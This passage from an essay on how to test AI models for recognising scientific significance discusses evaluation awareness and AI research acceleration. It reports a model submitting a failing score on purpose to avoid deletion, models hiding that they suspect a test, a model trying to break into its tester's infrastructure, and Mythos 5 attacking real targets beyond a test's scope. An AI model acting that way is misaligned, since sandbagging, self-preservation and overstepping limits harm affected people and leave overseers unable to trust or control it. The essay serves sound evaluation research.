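**Leading prompts.** A model instructed to "report anything notable" can infer that there is probably something notable to report. A report template with a box for key findings has the same effect. Most existing examples of good judgement by models have this weakness, including Gemini's generalisation of an Erdős result, which mathematicians had asked it to make interesting. Testers can still ask leading questions after the run. If a model never mentioned the lamp but picks it out immediately when asked which reading mattered most, it had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it. That failure is probably easier for a developer to fix than a lack of knowledge.

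**Memorised reputations.** Hiding names removes meaning as well as fame, so the designers also need to test obscure but important results disguised in the same way. If hits on those also fall from 16 to 11, the loss of meaning would be enough to explain the drop. If only hits on the famous results fall, reputation is the likelier explanation. Tests set in invented worlds avoid the problem, as long as the laws of those worlds aren't real ones with new labels.

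**Overclaiming.** Language models tend to call things significant. False alarms lower *d*′, but only if the graders can tell when a model is flagging a result as significant and when it is just being polite about the data. One solution is to make each flag use up part of the model's own budget, for instance by triggering a repeat of the experiment.

Experts may disagree about a result's importance or recognise it late. Before discussion, the researchers in the TASTE study agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Time settles some disagreements, but if a result is old enough for its importance to be clear, the model was probably trained on text about it. If the result is newer, experts may not yet know whether it matters. Researchers could have a model flag important results in new papers, seal its choices as Lavoisier sealed his note, and open them in ten years, but by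 then nobody would be using the model.

Tests set in invented worlds avoid the wait to see which results turn out to matter, because the designers already know what follows from what. But these tests measure something narrower than importance, the number of other questions a result helps to answer. Scientists also care which questions it helps to answer, and a result that cures one disease may matter more than one that explains fifty curiosities. A good score in an invented world is evidence of one large part of the ability to recognise significance.

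**Training on the test.** Rewarding a model for following up readings that explain other anomalies might teach it a useful scientific habit, but it might equally teach it that planted results tend to turn up halfway through a run. Jaffe and Sherburn kept their TasteVal tasks secret for this reason. Secrecy matters even more here, since seeing one such job reveals that there is something to find in the next. New worlds built by different designers would also help.

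A model could cheat by finding the designers' list of important results, so the list has to stay off any machine the model can reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. AISI treats its figures for cheating as minimums because the monitor that looks for cheating misses some cases.

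### Models that suspect a test

The most serious of these problems is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers evaluators expect. It also reports that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. A simulated laboratory is likely to contain both.

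AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This is only a hit rate. A model that raised the same possibility in 96% of its real jobs would have a *d*′ of 0, meaning it couldn't tell tests from real work, though its suspicion could still affect what it did in both.

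There is other evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that could separate test prompts from real-use prompts. The probes also classified existing safety tests correctly, which suggests that the model already represents those tests as artificial.

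Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified AISI's evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%.

Models' awareness of being tested would do little harm if they behaved the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance and criticises Anthropic for providing little or no estimate of it. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found signs connecting test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or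 worse, or by how much.

A model that suspects it is in a safety test has an obvious reason to behave well. In a test of recognising significance, suspicion could have several effects. For example, the model may assume that any odd reading was planted and flag more of everything. If it went from flagging 16 significant and 6 trivial results to flagging 18 and 10, its *d*′ would fall slightly, from 1.37 to 1.28. The matched trivial results therefore give some protection, because a model can't do well just by guessing that something was planted.

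They give less protection against a model that also guesses that some of the oddities are decoys. Such a model would work harder to sort them. Its score would show what it can do when it is trying to do well on a test, which is useful to know, but not how it would treat a strange reading in routine work.

A model might also correctly decide that nothing it finds in a simulated laboratory matters to anyone. If it then filled in the table and ignored the lamp, it would get a low score because it understood its situation well. An artificial test can therefore reveal less about the judgement of a model with better situational awareness.

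A model may also score low on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they know they are being tested.

One way to measure the problem is to run the same planted results in a crude simulation, in a realistic one, and after telling the model that it is being tested. If *d*′ hardly changes, suspicion probably isn't driving the score. A better remedy may be to use real results instead of planted ones. Laboratories have many finished projects that they haven't yet published, including some in which a staff member noticed something important in the data. Testers could give a model the raw data and the original routine assignment, and see whether it notices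 too. The data, the result and the assignment would all be real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar setting, though to test how models behave as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The drawback is that real projects don't come in matched pairs, so testers would have to find equally surprising dead ends in the same records.

### What a pass would show about agency

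Passing the test would be evidence that a model can pick out what matters. Some people would conclude from this that the model has agency, the ability to choose and pursue courses of action based on its goals and what it has learned. Showing that the model understands why a result holds would take further questions of the kind Krenn and colleagues proposed.

The evidence for agency has to come from the copied runs, where the important result changes what the model does without anyone asking. A flag in a final report isn't evidence of agency, because a separate program could read the finished table, score each entry and mark the highest without ever choosing what to do next.

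Even a change of plan is weak evidence by itself that a system recognises significance, because AM's rules also reordered its agenda after an unexpected finding. This counts as a little agency under a generous definition, but AM would have done the same regardless of what anyone wanted the results for.

Testers can check whether a model takes its goals into account by changing the goal and keeping the result the same. Suppose the substances are candidates for lining a furnace that is always dark. The lamp effect is still a general law, but it matters much less to this project, so a sensible researcher would note it and move on. A model that spends half its budget on lamps in both versions is chasing general laws out of habit rather than judging how much a finding matters to the project.

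The testers can also include cases where the follow-up fails. If the effect disappears once the model controls for the lamp's heat, the model should drop the idea and stop relying on it in later plans. Persistence is good evidence of agency only when the model can also give up. Claude has shown both tendencies, since one copy persisted with an idea in the HAWK project that another had dismissed, while Claude had to be persuaded to continue with AES.

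The scoring must not reward models for abandoning their assignments. An agent that finds something important can make a proposal to its supervisor, run a small check within its budget, or recommend that an expert look at it, as Claude did with its August result. Any of these should count fully as a change of plan. If only large departures from the assignment counted, developers who trained for the test would teach their models to exceed their instructions.

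### What a pass would show about situational awareness

An incident in July 2026 illustrates that a model can act with determination while having little awareness of its situation. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on, as was then its practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one evaluation it attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on.

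Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

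So Mythos 5 could give the right answer about whom its actions affected and then act as if it had not. A test made up only of questions about a model's situation would miss this, just as one made up only of ranking theorems would miss a failure to act on the ranking. This is also a reason for caution about the 96% figure, because a model that often suspects it is being tested may be wrong in the cases where the consequences are real.

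A model could recognise that the lamp explains three odd readings without knowing what it is, who is using it or whether the laboratory exists, so this task requires no situational awareness. To test situational awareness, the designers would have to add cases where a result's importance depends on facts about the world that are not in the data.

Novelty is the easiest element to add to the test. The designers can put half of the important results in a library that the model can search. A model with a good grasp of its position would check the library and present the results it found there as confirmations. Claude searched the literature this way before writing up its August result.

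To test whether the model knows who is affected, the designers can plant the same software weakness in two programs, one that a hospital uses to schedule surgery and one that nobody has run for years. Only a model that finds out who uses each program can tell which discovery is urgent. The designers can also check what the model does with the urgent one, since it would be reasonable to tell a supervisor privately but not to post the details in public. People made these judgements about the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December.

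It is harder to test whether a model knows that its setting is real, because safe tests rarely use real settings. Testers could give the model harmless real and simulated tasks, such as requests to reorganise a spreadsheet, and calculate *d*′ for its judgements about which are real. They should also grade its reasons, because a model that says "this must be a simulation" for a bad reason will sometimes be right. Mythos 5 shows what can happen when a model reasons this way and is wrong.

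### What a pass would show about research autonomy

Research autonomy is the ability to choose, carry out and judge research without human steering. Passing every version of the test would show that a model can judge results from a project somebody else designed. TasteVal adds evidence that models can choose efficient experiments when people supply the goal, but neither the test nor TasteVal shows that a model can choose the goal.

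To test whether a model recognises significance, researchers could give it and some human researchers the same field, budget and several months, but no assignment. Experts would later compare the findings without knowing who made them. The comparison would be subject to the disagreements and delays that affect all expert judgements of importance, but it would test the whole research process, including whether the model notices that a project is not making progress and starts a better one.

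The testers would also have to account for the researcher's guidance. In the AES project, the researcher's few messages contained no cryptography but kept Claude from changing the target or settling for something easy. Testers could rerun the project without those messages. If the new runs mostly ended with an attack on some easier cipher, the researcher supplied much of the judgement in the original project.

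Evidence from the AI companies themselves is mostly about speed. The most thorough study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

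Doubling the pace of research is a large effect, but AI systems could achieve it without being good at research judgement. Suppose a project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend two weeks deciding what to try and what the results mean, and eight writing code and running experiments. If AI cuts the eight weeks to three, the project takes five weeks and the pace has doubled, while people still make every judgement about what matters.

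Good judgement can also make research faster by avoiding experiments that would have led nowhere. Some of the acceleration at Anthropic may well come from this. But METR's public report doesn't break the acceleration down by stage of research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where people have already decided what counts as better.

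By these measures, recognising significance may even slow research down. If a model persuaded its laboratory to spend a month investigating a strange reading, benchmark gains for that month would be smaller, much as Röntgen's seven weeks on X-rays delayed the work he had planned.

A less prominent but more relevant finding in METR's report is that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. This is direct evidence against full research autonomy in that field as of October 2026. It is weaker evidence about recognition, since a model might recognise that an idea matters but lack the ability, computing budget or permission to carry it out.

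The argument over Anthropic's safety threshold is also about speed. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version expressed less certainty about this, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), saying that the company seemed to her to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

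On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The difference between 1.97 and 2 may decide which safety rules apply, and a company is right to act on a forecast if waiting for proof would be dangerous. But a forecast about future models can't be evidence of what current ones recognise.

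Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports, from Google DeepMind's October figures, that AI wrote most of the company's production code, that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. This does not necessarily mean that AI made the other 12% of changes autonomously.

However, the figure combines steering a model, such as by telling it which problem to solve, with smaller contributions, such as correcting a variable name. A change that needed no help also shows little judgement if it was a routine update that a person had put on a list. It would be more useful to know how many changes began with a model's own observation that something was wrong or worth trying, and how many of those observations turned out to be right. Both companies presumably have the logs to work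 this out, including the false alarms.
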